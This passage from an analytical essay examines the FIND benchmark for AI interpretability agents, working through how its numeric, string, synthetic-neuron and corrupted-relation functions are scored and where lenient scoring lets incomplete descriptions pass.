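The reciprocal function, 1/x, causes another problem. Its outputs grow without limit near zero, and so does the average of their squares. In practice a tester uses a finite set of inputs, and if one of them is very close to zero, its enormous output dominates both halves of the formula. An answer that is right at that input will pass almost regardless of its accuracy elsewhere.

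### The odds of finding a corrupted interval

Finite corrupted intervals are between 5 and 20 units long, within a range of 256 units. A random query misses an interval of 12.5 units, the midpoint of those lengths, with a probability of 1 − 12.5/256, or about 0.951. The probability that 20 random queries all miss it is 0.951²⁰, or about 37 percent. For an interval of 5 units, the probability is about 67 percent, and for one of 20 units it is about 20 percent.

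Evenly spaced queries are far better than random ones. If the interpreter spaces its queries less than 5 units apart, it is certain to hit any interval at least 5 units long. Covering the full range takes 53 queries, including one at each end, spaced about 4.92 units apart. GPT-4 sent almost twice that many in one call when looking for the drop in the tanh function.

Locating the ends of the interval is not much harder. Each end lies between a query with a normal output and one with an odd output. A second call with 50 evenly spaced queries in each of these two gaps narrows both ends down to about 0.1. Two calls are therefore enough to find and measure a typical corrupted interval, while GPT-4 averaged about four exchanges per function. Even with queries inside the interval, the corruption may be hard to recognize if the function is close to its average there, as with |x| between 61 and 67.

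This suggests that on this family the agents of 2023 lacked a search routine that a programmer could write in a few lines, rather than a deep ability to reason about functions. Schwettmann and colleagues propose giving agents extra tools for sampling. The search routine works so well here because numbers are ordered and the generator never makes a finite interval shorter than 5 units. Countries and gemstones have no such order, and the exceptions in a function learned by a real network have no guaranteed minimum size.

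### Passing without the exception, or without the rule

Finding the interval makes little difference to the score. Take |x| again and replace its values between 100 and 112 with 64. Suppose an interpreter misses this entirely and submits code for plain |x|. Its squared error is zero outside the interval. Inside, the error grows from 36 to 48, and the total squared error is

(48³ − 36³)/3 = 21,312

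The corrupted function's total squared output over the whole range is about 1,312,000. Dividing the first number by this total gives an NMSE of 0.016, less than a sixth of the permitted maximum.

Code for plain |x| would still pass with any finite corrupted interval that the generator can make. The worst case is an interval of 20 units centered on zero, where |x| is very small and the corrupted function returns 64. Plain |x| then has an NMSE of 0.047. If the generator instead replaces everything above 25, which is 40 percent of the range, plain |x| still passes with an NMSE of 0.095. It fails only when the replaced region starts at about 21 or lower.

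The paper's own example of a corrupted numeric function shows the reverse case, in which the rule, |x|, survives inside the interval and the generator replaces everything outside it. If the interval is finite, the rule holds for at most 20 of the 256 units, and the rest of the graph is a flat line at 64. An interpreter could submit code that returns 64 for every input. That code's NMSE would be at most 0.072, so the interpreter would pass without finding the rule at all. It seems strange for a benchmark of interpreters to accept an answer that omits the only part of the function where the output varies, even though "always 64" explains most of the behavior and interpreters are told to give a simple description that does so.

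The benchmark contains the information needed for a stricter test. Interpreters have to state the limits of any odd interval, and the true limits are available from the generator, so a tester could compare the two directly. Schwettmann and colleagues mention this as a possible extension. Without this comparison, a higher numeric success rate would not show that interpreters had become better at finding exceptions.

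### Large constants and slightly wrong waves

The bias causes a different problem, because it adds to the size of the output without making the function any harder to describe. Consider a wave a·sin(x) + b, and suppose that the interpreter misses the wave and simply answers b. The error at each point is a·sin(x), whose square averages a²/2. The squared output averages a²/2 + b². The score is therefore

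NMSE = (a²/2) / (a²/2 + b²)

This is below 0.1 whenever |a| is less than about 0.47 times |b|. For example, 4·sin(x) + 10 swings between 6 and 14, but an interpreter that answers "always 10" has an NMSE of 0.074 and passes. If the scale and the bias are independent whole numbers from −30 to 30, about 24 percent of pairs meet this condition.

By contrast, the same rule is very strict for a wave with no bias. Suppose the function is sin(x) and the interpreter answers sin(1.01x). The height and center are right, and the frequency is off by only 1 percent. The two waves match almost perfectly near zero but drift apart toward the ends of the range, and the NMSE is about 0.50. To pass, the interpreter would need to get the frequency right to within about 0.4 percent. Most people would consider sin(1.01x) a good description of sin(x), and certainly a better one than "always 10" is of 4·sin(x) +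 10.

GPT-4's 33 percent probably includes some answers that missed the function's essential behavior, and the other 67 percent probably includes some that were nearly right. The published rates don't show how common either kind is. A simple baseline would help, such as a program that queries the function at 20 inputs and always returns the average output. It would fail on nearly every straight line but pass on many waves and steps with a large bias, and on every noiseless constant function. Schwettmann and colleagues' table of results has no such baseline, and the program could quite possibly roughly match GPT-3.5's 12 percent.

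## FIND's string functions and the scoring of written descriptions

A string is a sequence of characters, such as "apple". Each of FIND's 1,000 string functions takes a string and returns an altered one. These functions have no noise or corrupted regions, so a repeated query always gets the same output and the rule has no planted exceptions. The difficulty comes from composition, which 70 percent of the string functions use, compared with 15 percent of the numeric functions. The remaining 30 percent of the string functions are atomic.

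The atomic functions include common text operations, such as reversing a string, adding text to it, replacing one letter with another and converting the string to capitals. Others come from Copycat, a program that Douglas Hofstadter, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues wrote to model how people make analogies. In a typical Copycat puzzle, "abc" changes to "abd", and the solver has to decide what "ijk" changes to. Most people say "ijl", because they take the rule to be "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". But "change the last letter to d" also fits the example and gives "ijd", and "change every c to d" leaves "ijk" as it is.

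FIND turns this puzzle into a function called shift_last. A Copycat solver gets one example and has to choose the most natural reading, whereas a FIND interpreter can query "ijk" and see the output. This removes an ambiguity in single-example puzzles, where a wrong answer may follow a reasonable rule. *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) reports that GPT-4's wrong answers to such puzzles were often of this kind. In the same experiments, people did better than GPT-4 alone but no better than GPT-4 with the ability to run code. FIND let GPT-4 run only the hidden function, so some of its failures on strings may come from mistakes in handling letters rather than in reasoning about rules.

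### "Apple" in both orders

Schwettmann and colleagues are inconsistent about which way shift_last moves the last letter. In their text, "abc" becomes "abd", a forward shift. In their table of examples, "apple" becomes "appld", a backward shift, but the same table lists "flppa" as the result of shifting the last letter and then reversing, which requires "e" to become "f". Two of the three examples shift forward, as does the Copycat puzzle, so "appld" is probably an error. The examples below assume a forward shift.

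The order of the two functions in a string composition can matter. If the last letter is shifted forward by one before the string is reversed, "apple" becomes "applf" and then "flppa". If the string is reversed first, "apple" becomes "elppa" and then "elppb". Another composition, which reverses the string and replaces every "a" with "b", also turns "apple" into "elppb".

| Query | Shift last letter, then reverse | Reverse, then shift last letter | Reverse, then replace a with b |
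|---|---|---|---|
| apple | flppa | elppb | elppb |
| arrow | xorra | worrb | worrb |
| dog | hod | goe | god |
| agenda | bdnega | adnegb | bdnegb |

One query is enough to distinguish the two orders of shifting and reversing. Distinguishing "reverse, then shift" from "reverse, then replace" requires a more carefully chosen query, because the two agree on every word that begins with "a" and has no other "a" in it. An interpreter that tried only "apple", "arrow" and "amber" could take each result as support for whichever rule it proposed first. Either "dog", which contains no "a", or "agenda", which contains two, would distinguish the rules.

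Some differently described functions give the same output for every input, so no query can tell them apart. Reversing a string and then shifting its last letter gives the same output as shifting its first letter and then reversing it. Reversing a string and replacing a single letter also gives the same result in either order. Order does matter for capitalizing and replacing. If "a" is replaced with "b", "apple" becomes "BPPLE" when the replacement comes first but "APPLE" when capitalizing comes first, because no lowercase "a" is left to replace. The generator excludes pairs that cancel out, such as reversing twice, but the stated rule would not exclude pairs with a redundant step, such as capitalizing twice.

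### Ten exact matches

The only complication in the string family is that a function may combine several operations, which the instructions mention. The interpreter's final answer consists of a description in words and Python code, which Schwettmann and colleagues score separately.

The tester scores the code by running it and the hidden function on ten test strings and checking whether the outputs are identical. Numeric code can pass with a moderate average error, but string code gets no credit for a close output. If the correct output is "elppb", then "elppa" is as wrong as an empty string. Schwettmann and colleagues call this a binary test, but they do not say whether all ten outputs must match for a function to count as solved or whether each match earns a tenth of a point.

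If the code must match on all ten test strings, unusual inputs matter a great deal. Suppose an interpreter correctly describes shift_last except for strings ending in "z". Its code might wrap around to "a", leave the "z" unchanged, or add one to the character code, which gives "{". Only one of these can match the hidden function. If a tenth of possible test strings involve a special case like this, code that gets everything else right has a 35 percent chance of matching on ten random strings (0.9¹⁰).

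Running the code settles ambiguities in the wording. FIND's "capitalize" function turns "apple" into "APPLE", while Python's command of the same name turns it into "Apple". The description "capitalizes the word" could mean either, but the code's output shows which meaning is intended.

### Choosing one pair from three

A written description can't be run as code, so FIND uses a language model to judge it. In the *three-choice test*, which Schwettmann and colleagues call a "unit test", the judge reads the interpreter's description and sees three input-output pairs. One pair comes from the hidden function, and the two distractors come from randomly chosen FIND functions of the same type. The judge picks the pair that best fits the description, and repeats this for ten different sets of three per function. A judge that guessed at random would be right about a third of the time.

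Suppose the hidden function shifts the last letter and then reverses the string, and an interpreter describes it as "reverses the string". The judge might see these three pairs:

- apple → flppa
- lemon → LEMON
- banana → bbnbnb

None of the three choices is an exact reversal of "apple", but "flppa" is the nearest, so the judge picks it and the description scores a point. The description "rearranges the letters" would probably have scored the point too. Code that only reverses the string would return "elppa" and would fail on practically every test string, because the hidden function also changes a letter each time. The same partly correct description can therefore score close to 0 when tested as code and close to 1 on the three-choice test.

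The description can lead to the wrong choice only if a distractor also involves reversal. If one of the pairs were "lemon → nomel", it would fit "reverses the string" better than the correct pair does. How often this happens depends on the mix of functions. If one in ten of the other string functions reversed its input, 81 percent of the sets would have no reversal in either distractor (0.9²), and the description would score at least 0.81 despite omitting half of the composition.

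The test is easy because the distractors are random, not because of the format. Suppose all three pairs used "apple" as the input and the outputs were "flppa", "elppa" and "elppb". A judge who read "reverses the string" would wrongly pick "elppa". Only a description that mentioned the shifted letter would lead the judge to the right output.

### GPT-4's two scores

The two methods gave very different results for the same string functions.

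| Interpreter | Code, exact match | Words, three-choice test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 0 | 0.33 |

The scales are not comparable, since an uninformative answer scores about 0 by code and 0.33 on the three-choice test. Both Llama-2 models scored exactly what guessing would produce, which suggests that the three-choice figures are the average share of correct choices, not the share of functions that an interpreter described adequately. If so, a judge that recognized the correct pair 73 percent of the time and guessed otherwise would score 0.82.

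When Schwettmann and colleagues present individual descriptions, they mark a three-choice score as a success if it is above 0.33. Four correct choices out of ten are enough, and a judge that guesses at random will get at least four right for 44 percent of functions. A success mark therefore means very little unless the score is well above 0.33.

An interpreter that wrote perfect code for every atomic function, the easier part of the family, and failed on every composition would get a code score of about 0.30, which is higher than GPT-4's.

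Schwettmann and colleagues attribute the gap to the three-choice test's tolerance of vague or slightly inaccurate descriptions. This is surely part of the explanation, but GPT-4 may also have described some functions correctly and then written faulty code. It could not test its code, and a single error in indexing a string can make all ten outputs wrong. In those cases, the exact-match score would understate the accuracy of the descriptions.

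A rough calculation suggests that the judge could usually match GPT-4's description to the right input-output pair even when GPT-4's code was wrong. Assume that 23 percent of its programs were fully correct and that their descriptions scored 0.956, the judge's accuracy on true descriptions of string functions. For the overall average to be 0.82, the descriptions that came with incorrect programs must have averaged about 0.78. Those descriptions probably captured at least part of what most of the functions do, such as one of the two operations, but the calculation can't show whether they captured the whole rule.

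Neither figure is therefore a good estimate of the share of string functions GPT-4 understood. The true share is probably between them, but they are far apart. Comparing scores across the two methods would be even more misleading, since GPT-3.5's 0.66 for descriptions in words is almost three times GPT-4's 0.23 for code.

A tester could narrow the range by giving each description to a separate programmer, human or machine, who has not seen the function, and running the resulting code. The new code should match the function if the description contains the full rule, but it would fail in the same way as the old code if the description is only "reverses the string".

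### Training and checking the judge

The judge is Vicuna-13B, an open chat model based on Meta's LLaMA, which Schwettmann and colleagues fine-tuned for this task. GPT-4 was a strong judge without extra training, but using it for every test would have been expensive. Companies also retire old model versions, so later researchers might have been unable to reproduce the scores.

To make the training data, the researchers showed GPT-4 the code of each string function and synthetic neural module and asked it to describe the function in words. They then combined each description with one correct example and two distractors, in random order, and trained Vicuna to pick the correct example. The training set had 30,000 items, divided evenly between strings and FIND's two kinds of synthetic module. One kind, "entities", responds to words related to a concept, and the other, "relations", maps words to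 facts, such as countries to capitals.

Schwettmann and colleagues compared four possible judges by giving them true descriptions, for which a perfect judge would always choose correctly.

| Category | Vicuna-13B before training | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Vicuna-13B after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0.345 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.956 |
| Entities | 0.390 | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Relations | 0.400 | 0.888 | 0.952 | 0.998 |

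Strings were the hardest category for the three strongest judges. GPT-3.5 almost always matched a concept to a related word but chose the wrong string example about a third of the time. Judging a string description requires applying the rule letter by letter, while general knowledge is enough to see that "tree" is related to botany.

The trained judge's accuracy of 0.956 was measured on true descriptions, so it can't rule out bias in the scores. The judge was trained on descriptions of the same functions it later judged, so it may have learned which outputs go with which kinds of wording. A vague description could then score well because the judge supplied the missing details from its training. The training descriptions were also all meant to be true, so the judge wasn't trained on wrong or incomplete ones, which a benchmark most needs to catch. And since GPT-4 wrote all the training descriptions,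 the judge may handle GPT-4's phrasing better than another interpreter's. None of this proves that the scores are biased.

A comparison with human judges partly addresses the problem, because it includes the imperfect descriptions that GPT-4 wrote as an interpreter. Schwettmann and colleagues paid online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to answer the same questions as the judge for 25 entity functions and 25 relation functions, with three people answering each question. On GPT-4's descriptions of entities, the people chose correctly 70.8 percent of the time and the judge 66.0 percent. On relations, the people chose correctly 70.0 percent of the time and the judge 71.5 percent.

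The judge's scores and the people's scores also ranked the descriptions similarly. Spearman's rank correlation between them was 0.904 for entities and 0.89 for relations, where 1 means that both sets of scores put the functions in the same order and about 0 means that the orders are unrelated. This is good evidence that the trained model can stand in for a human judge on those two categories. It doesn't show that the test is strict, because the human test used the same random distractors.

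The comparison with human judgment left out strings because they might require expertise or computational tools. The 0.82 for strings therefore depends on a judge that nobody compared with humans on imperfect string descriptions. The exclusion seems overcautious for a pair such as "apple → flppa", which most people could check by hand.

### The case against grading the wording directly

GPT-4 overlooked differences such as the one between "transportation" and "road transportation" when it used the simpler method of comparing the interpreter's description directly with the true one. Schwettmann and colleagues prefer the three-choice test because a tester can choose examples that isolate a specific behavior. A pair such as "bus" and "helicopter" would show whether a description had the right scope.

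This is a good argument for carefully chosen examples, but FIND draws its distractors at random. "Transportation" would score lower than "road transportation" only when a distractor was about another form of transport. FIND has 140 single-concept entity functions, including one for air transport and one for rail transport. If the two distractors were drawn uniformly from the other 139, one of these two functions would appear in only about 3 percent of the sets. Even then, a judge who had read "transportation" would have a fair chance of guessing correctly between "bus" and "helicopter". The overly broad description would lose a point or two out of a hundred, hardly more than under direct grading.

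Schwettmann and colleagues concede that descriptions can score well on their test despite being vague, general or slightly wrong, and they suspect that this also hides missed exceptions in the factual mappings. They suggest that anyone interested in exceptions include more examples from the affected part of the domain. A similar change would help with strings, where the distractors could come from functions that share one operation with the hidden function or apply the same operations in a different order. Schwettmann and colleagues have published the complete 2023 conversations, so other researchers could rescore GPT-4's descriptions against harder distractors without running GPT-4 again.

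## FIND's synthetic neurons and factual mappings with exceptions

FIND's remaining 275 functions, the synthetic neural modules, depend on the meanings of words. No short program can decide whether "bicycle" has to do with road transport, so Schwettmann and colleagues put Vicuna-13B, which they also fine-tuned to act as the judge, inside each function. When the interpreter submits a word, the function's script inserts it into a fixed prompt that is hidden from the interpreter, sends the prompt to Vicuna and prints the result.

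Of these modules, 200 are neurons that respond to one or two concepts, and 75 are factual mappings.

### How a prompt becomes a neuron

The prompt for a neuron tells Vicuna to return 1 if the input is related to a certain concept and 0 otherwise. The script then looks up the probabilities that Vicuna gave to the two digits, p₁ for "1" and p₀ for "0", and prints

f(x) = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

If Vicuna assigns a probability of 0.60 to "1", 0.20 to "0" and the remaining 0.20 to other tokens, the output is 0.75. The formula turns the answer to a yes-or-no question into a graded response between 0 and 1, which is closer to how a real neuron behaves.

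For 140 of the neurons, the prompt names a single concept from Wikidata, a public database of facts. The concepts range from the very broad, such as "science" and "art", to "lighthouses", "professional wrestling" and "The Walt Disney Company". Some overlap heavily, such as "burials graves and memorials" and "cemeteries and graves", which have separate neurons.

The other 60 neurons have two concepts, whereas SASC's method assumes only one, and Vicuna is instructed to return 1 if the input is related to either. The instructions for interpreters mention that a neuron may have more than one concept, but an interpreter that has found one can explain every high output so far and has little reason to keep looking. Missing the second concept also loses less than half of the points. If the ten items of the three-choice test were split evenly between the concepts, a description that named only one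 would score about 6.7 out of 10 on average, from five correct choices plus a third of the other five.

### Twenty-five words for "road transport"

Schwettmann and colleagues print GPT-4's whole conversation with the "road transport" neuron. GPT-4 tried 25 words in four calls.

| Call | High or intermediate outputs | Outputs close to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | car 0.98 | cat, dog, fish, tree, house |
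| 2 | bicycle 0.41 | love, hate, happiness, sadness, airplane |
| 3 | bus 0.98, train 0.13 | boat, walking, running, swimming, lion, television |
| 4 | motorcycle 0.95, scooter 0.54 | helicopter, submarine, spaceship |

GPT-4 searched sensibly. It began with unrelated everyday words, one of which, "car", got a high output. It added two more vehicles in the second call, and in the third it compared road vehicles with trains, boats and ways of moving without a vehicle. It then suspected that the neuron responded to ground transportation, and tested this in the fourth call with two more road vehicles and three vehicles that travel through air, water or space. Its final description was that the neuron is selective for "ground transportation vehicles".

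That description is good but not exact. Trains are ground transportation, yet "train" scored only 0.13, far below "bus". GPT-4's wording combines road and rail, although their scores differed widely. Gordon gives the neuron's true label as "ground transportation", which would make the answer almost perfect, but FIND's list has "road transport" and a separate neuron for rail. The word "vehicles" may also be too narrow. Vicuna's prompt covers anything related to road transport, which ought to include "highway" and "traffic light", but GPT-4 tested no such words.

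GPT-4 was also lucky in its first call. Language models tend to try words like "car" first, and "car" happened to belong to the hidden concept. If the concept had been lighthouses, GPT-4 would have learned nothing about it from the same six words.

### Twenty-five relations, each with two exceptions

The factual mappings work similarly, except that the script prints Vicuna's answer instead of a probability. For the country-to-capital function, the script prompts Vicuna to return the capital if the input is a country and "undefined" otherwise. Schwettmann and colleagues wrote 25 such relations, then made two corrupted versions of each by adding an instruction to also return "undefined" for part of the domain. This gives 75 functions in total.

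| Relation | First exception | Second exception |
|---|---|---|
| Country → capital | Countries in Asia | Countries in South America |
| U.S. city → state | Cities in California | Cities in Texas |
| Person's name → likely gender | Names beginning with T | Names beginning with S |
| Gemstone → color | Red gemstones | Blue gemstones |
| Book → author | Books from before 1900 | Books from after 1900 |
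| Head of state → country | Men | Women |

The exceptions represent gaps that a real network might have because of biased training data. For instance, a network trained on few examples of female politicians might identify the parties of male politicians but not of female ones, and an auditor would want a description of the network to mention this.

Schwettmann and colleagues describe the corrupted part as a small region of the domain, which fits California better than the last two rows. The two exceptions for books together cover nearly every book, so at least one must remove a large share. Most heads of state in history have been men, so the version that excludes men returns "undefined" for most of its domain, including Lincoln, Napoleon and de Gaulle. An interpreter could easily conclude that the function had nothing to do with heads of state.

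The exceptions are also hard to recognize, because the function normally returns "undefined" for inputs outside its domain. An "undefined" may mean that the input is the wrong kind of thing, that it falls under the exception, or that Vicuna made a mistake. To tell which, the interpreter has to try several similar inputs and see whether they all return "undefined".

### Outputs that don't fit the label

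That third possibility, a mistake by Vicuna, means that a synthetic neuron's official label may not match its behavior. The label is only the concept named in the prompt, while the behavior depends on how Vicuna responds to that prompt. The numeric and string functions mostly avoid this problem, since a string function, for example, does exactly what its code specifies. SASC's embedding-based modules have the same weakness as the synthetic neurons.

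To check the neurons, Schwettmann and colleagues asked people for ten words related to each concept, such as "humidity", "temperature" and "atmosphere" for "climate". They ran these words through the concept's neuron, along with ten random words from the rest of the dataset. The neurons' outputs averaged 0.85 for the related words and 0.08 for the random ones, but some neurons separated the two groups much less well.

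| Concept | Mean output, related words | Mean output, random words |
|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 0.997 | 0.042 |
| Hiking | 0.384 | 0.018 |
| Proteins | 0.399 | 0.072 |
| Art | 0.991 | 0.457 |
| The relationship of an element to its class | 0.893 | 0.708 |

Some neurons respond too little to words related to their own concept, and five of the 140 averaged below 0.5 on those words. The average for "hiking" could mean that all ten related words got middling outputs, or that about four got high outputs and the rest got almost nothing. In the second case, an interpreter might accurately describe the part of hiking that the neuron responds to and still lose points on words from the other part. The loss would probably be modest, because the distractors in the three-choice test are usually unrelated to the concept.

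Other neurons respond to too many words. Schwettmann and colleagues write that Vicuna's outputs reliably separate related from unrelated words for every concept. This is doubtful for "the relationship of an element to its class", where ten random words averaged 0.708. The concept is so abstract that nearly any word could count as related, and Vicuna apparently treated most words that way. The most accurate description of this neuron is something like "gives a high output for most words". A judge given that description would have no reason to choose one of three words over another, so it would score about 3.3 out of 10, the same as a description with no information. An interpreter that guessed "categories and their members" would score higher, although that describes the neuron's behavior less accurately.

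Human judges who read a neuron's true label picked the right word out of three options 97.5 percent of the time, so the labels fit the words that people chose. The mismatch is therefore between those words and Vicuna's outputs. The interpreter has access only to the outputs, but the grade depends on the label's intended meaning.

Biases that Vicuna learned in training create a similar mismatch. Schwettmann and colleagues mention that a neuron for mathematics might respond more strongly to "men" than to "women". Auditors look for this kind of bias, but an interpreter that reported it would get no credit, because FIND scores only the biases its makers planted.

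For the factual mappings, Schwettmann and colleagues ran ten Wikidata inputs through each function and found that Vicuna's answers were right 91.2 percent of the time. If errors were spread evenly, an interpreter that made ten queries within the domain would have a 60 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong output (1 − 0.912¹⁰). But the errors are surely uneven. Vicuna probably makes fewer mistakes about which continent a country is in than about the length of a river or the height of a country's tallest skyscraper, both of which are among the 25 relations. A cluster of wrong answers about small countries would look like a planted exception, and an interpreter that reported it would be marked wrong under the benchmark's rule even though it had described the function correctly.

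The family is useful despite these defects, because most neurons separate related from random words very well, and real networks are messy too. But the defects make a small difference between two good interpreters less meaningful. A tester could reduce the problem by dropping the worst neurons, or by choosing test words according to the function's measured outputs instead of its label.

### Ready-made examples against free choice

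For the synthetic modules, Schwettmann and colleagues compared three ways of giving the interpreter data. In the basic setting, the interpreter chose all of its own queries, as in the "road transport" conversation. In the second setting, it received the outputs for ten exemplars and wrote a description from these alone. The researchers call this setting MILAN, after a method for describing neurons in image-processing networks that Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues presented in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*. In the third setting, the interpreter started with the ten exemplars and could then make its own queries.

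All the scores come from the three-choice test, where guessing gives 0.33.

| Interpreter | Neurons: own queries | Neurons: exemplars only | Neurons: both | Relations: own queries | Relations: exemplars only | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Llama-2, 70 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
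| Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Exemplars greatly improved the neuron descriptions, raising GPT-4's score from 0.56 to 0.89. If the judge either recognizes the right word or guesses, these scores mean that GPT-4's descriptions were informative about a third of the time without exemplars and about five times in six with them. GPT-3.5 rose from barely above chance to nearly GPT-4's level. Even the Llama-2 models, which often invented data when they had to run their own experiments, scored clearly above chance when given real outputs.

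Two of the ten exemplars were always related to the hidden concept, and the other eight were distractors. Schwettmann and colleagues drew the related ones from lists that people had written for that concept, so those people had already done the hardest part of the search. An interpreter that sees high outputs for "humidity" and "atmosphere" and low outputs for eight other words hardly needs to experiment. We therefore should not conclude that passive description beats experimentation.

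Truly random exemplars would have been far less useful. The lists for the 140 single concepts contain 1,400 words, ten per concept, so ten words drawn at random would have only about a 7 percent chance of including any from the right list. If the test words come from the same lists, which seems likely, the interpreter may also benefit from having already seen some of them among its exemplars.

One defense of the comparison is that researchers who study real neurons usually start with strongly activating examples, as SASC does. The exemplar setting imitates the stage after the search for those examples and leaves out the work of searching. For FIND's neurons that work would be small, since an interpreter could query all 1,400 words and keep the ones with the highest outputs. Schwettmann and colleagues see computing exemplars as one of many tools that a future agent could use.

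On relations, GPT-4 did slightly worse from exemplars alone (0.74) than with its own queries (0.78), and much better with both (0.92). Two examples narrow down a relation less than they narrow down a concept. If the two related exemplars are "Aida → Italian" and "Tosca → Italian", the function might return the language of an opera or the nationality of its composer. An interpreter could distinguish the two by testing Mozart's *Don Giovanni*, which has an Italian text and an Austrian composer, but only if it can make another query. The exemplars help GPT-4 find the right domain, and its own queries then help it identify the rule.

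Haklay and colleagues later found that an agent did no better than a describer with a fixed set of results, which fits this pattern. Before its first experiment, their agent received the results of two standard analyses on ten prompts from the task under study. Their comparison is therefore closer to FIND's "both" against "exemplars only" than to a test of unaided search, and for GPT-4 on neurons those two settings also tied. The agent used its experiments to check whether its hypotheses held in new cases, for instance by replacing two people in a sentence with a company and a client. A score based only on the final description does not directly reward these checks.

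### Two kinds of narrow search

Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that the agents' main limitation was that they searched too narrowly. Language models tend to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which don't help identify a concept like arachnids or *The New York Times*.

If one word in 200 is related to a concept, an agent that tries 25 words at random has an 88 percent chance of finding no related word. GPT-4 missed concepts even though its instructions for the neurons encouraged it to try many categories, including obscure and abstract words. The instructions for relations were more specific and suggested places, events and people, which may partly explain why GPT-4, without exemplars, did much better on relations than on neurons.

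The GPT-3.5 results are the best evidence for the diagnosis. The model scores 0.39 when it searches alone and 0.81 when it only has to describe ten outputs, so it can evidently write an adequate description but lacks the data when it searches alone. The low scores therefore reflect a weakness that is fairly easy to repair. For the relations, nine inputs would be enough to get a defined output from every clean function if Vicuna made no mistakes: France, Chicago, Barack Obama, the Eiffel Tower, *Carmen*, *Moby-Dick*, the Danube, lion and ruby. However, drawing up that list requires knowing FIND's 25 relations, and nobody has such a list for a real network.

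After finding a first informative output and working out the general rule, an agent must still look for inputs where the rule fails, and exemplars that illustrate the rule help little with this. More recent experiments suggest that language models remain weak at finding such exceptions. *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapts a classic psychology experiment in which people see three numbers, such as 2, 4 and 6, and must discover the rule the numbers follow. The rule is only that the numbers increase, but people often suppose something narrower, such as "even numbers going up by two", and keep testing examples that fit their guess.

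In the version for language models, every starting triple fits four different rules. On each of up to 45 turns, the model states its current guess, proposes a new triple and learns whether the triple follows the hidden rule. Jhaveri and colleagues tested eleven models, in some cases counting the same model separately with reasoning on and off. With ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6 percent for the small Qwen3-8B without reasoning to 73 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models that more often proposed triples that did not fit their current guess tended to succeed more often.

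Qwen3-32B with reasoning, a typical case, found 41 percent of the rules, and only about one in eight of the triples it tested contradicted its guess. The researchers then told it to pick a property of its last triple and construct a new triple with the opposite property. The share of tests that contradicted its guess rose to about one in three, and success rose to 61 percent. For the six models with reasoning, this prompt and a similar one raised average success from 42 to 56 percent. Turning reasoning on also improved success, but it didn't make the models test more triples that contradicted their guesses, so reasoning helps in some other way.

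The same bias may not explain why FIND's agents missed the exceptions, because finding an exception requires a different kind of test from the number game. The hidden rule in that game is usually broader than the player's guess, so the player learns most from examples that the guess excludes. In a corrupted relation, the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. An interpreter that believes the rule is "country to capital" will discover the exception by querying Peru, for which its guess predicts "Lima". This is a confirming test by Jhaveri and colleagues' definition, and they acknowledge that such a test can refute a guess that is too broad, a point that goes back to a criticism of the original psychology experiment.

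FIND's agents needed more varied confirming tests to find the exceptions. The prompt about opposites might still help, since "the opposite of a European country" could lead an agent to try another continent. For the "road transport" neuron, by contrast, GPT-4 needed to try to disprove its guess that the rule was about vehicles. Only a word outside that category, such as "highway", could have shown that the rule was broader.

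### Why missing an exception cost almost nothing

Schwettmann and colleagues report that the interpreter missed the exception in almost all cases, even though its instructions included a hint about exceptions. It usually described a corrupted relation in nearly the same words as the clean one.

Yet GPT-4 scored slightly higher on the corrupted relations than on the clean ones, so a reader who saw only the scores might think it handled exceptions very well.

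Most of the explanation is in how the researchers built the test. For a corrupted relation, only two of the ten test items come from the corrupted region. Take the function that maps countries to capitals except in South America, and suppose that an interpreter describes it as "maps countries to capitals". The judge should get the eight ordinary items right. On the other two, the correct pair is something like "Peru → undefined", which the description doesn't predict. If the judge guesses, it will be right a third of the time, so the expected score is

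8 + 2 × ⅓ ≈ 8.7 out of 10

A description that included the exception could score at most 10, so finding the exception adds at most about 1.3 points. The gain may well be smaller, because the judge can often do better than guess. The two distractors come from other relations, and in about 47 percent of sets neither has a country as its input. The judge might then see "Peru → undefined", "ruby → red" and "lion → meat", and could pick Peru from a description about countries even though Peru's output is wrong.

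An interpreter that has tried "dog" and "ruby" may truthfully add that the function returns "undefined" for inputs that are not countries. The judge may then match "Peru → undefined" to this remark and award the point, even though Peru is a country. The judge's training on these same functions could also make it more likely to award the point, by teaching it to associate a description of countries and capitals with "undefined" outputs.

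These considerations explain why the corrupted relations did not score much lower, but not why they scored higher. Schwettmann and colleagues again cite the test's tolerance, but tolerance alone should produce equal scores. The difference may be due to chance, since with only 25 clean relations and 50 corrupted ones, a few badly described functions could shift either average. Whatever the cause, the scores for corrupted relations are not evidence that an interpreter can find exceptions.

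Schwettmann and colleagues suggest adding test items from the corrupted region, but better distractors would also help. If the options were "Peru → undefined", "Peru → Lima" and "Peru → South America", a judge relying on the description "maps countries to capitals" would choose Lima and be wrong every time, instead of being right by luck in a third of cases. The table gives the expected score of a description that omits the exception but is otherwise correct, assuming the judge makes no other mistakes.

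| Items from the corrupted region | Judge guesses on those items | "Peru → Lima" is among the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 8.7 | 8 |
| 5 of 10 | 6.7 | 5 |

With five items and the harder distractors, a description that missed the exception would lose half of the points. The extra work would be small, because every corrupted relation in FIND has a clean counterpart. A tester could get "Peru → Lima" by running the same input through the clean function.

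## Programs, formal languages and equations compared with a Bayesian learner

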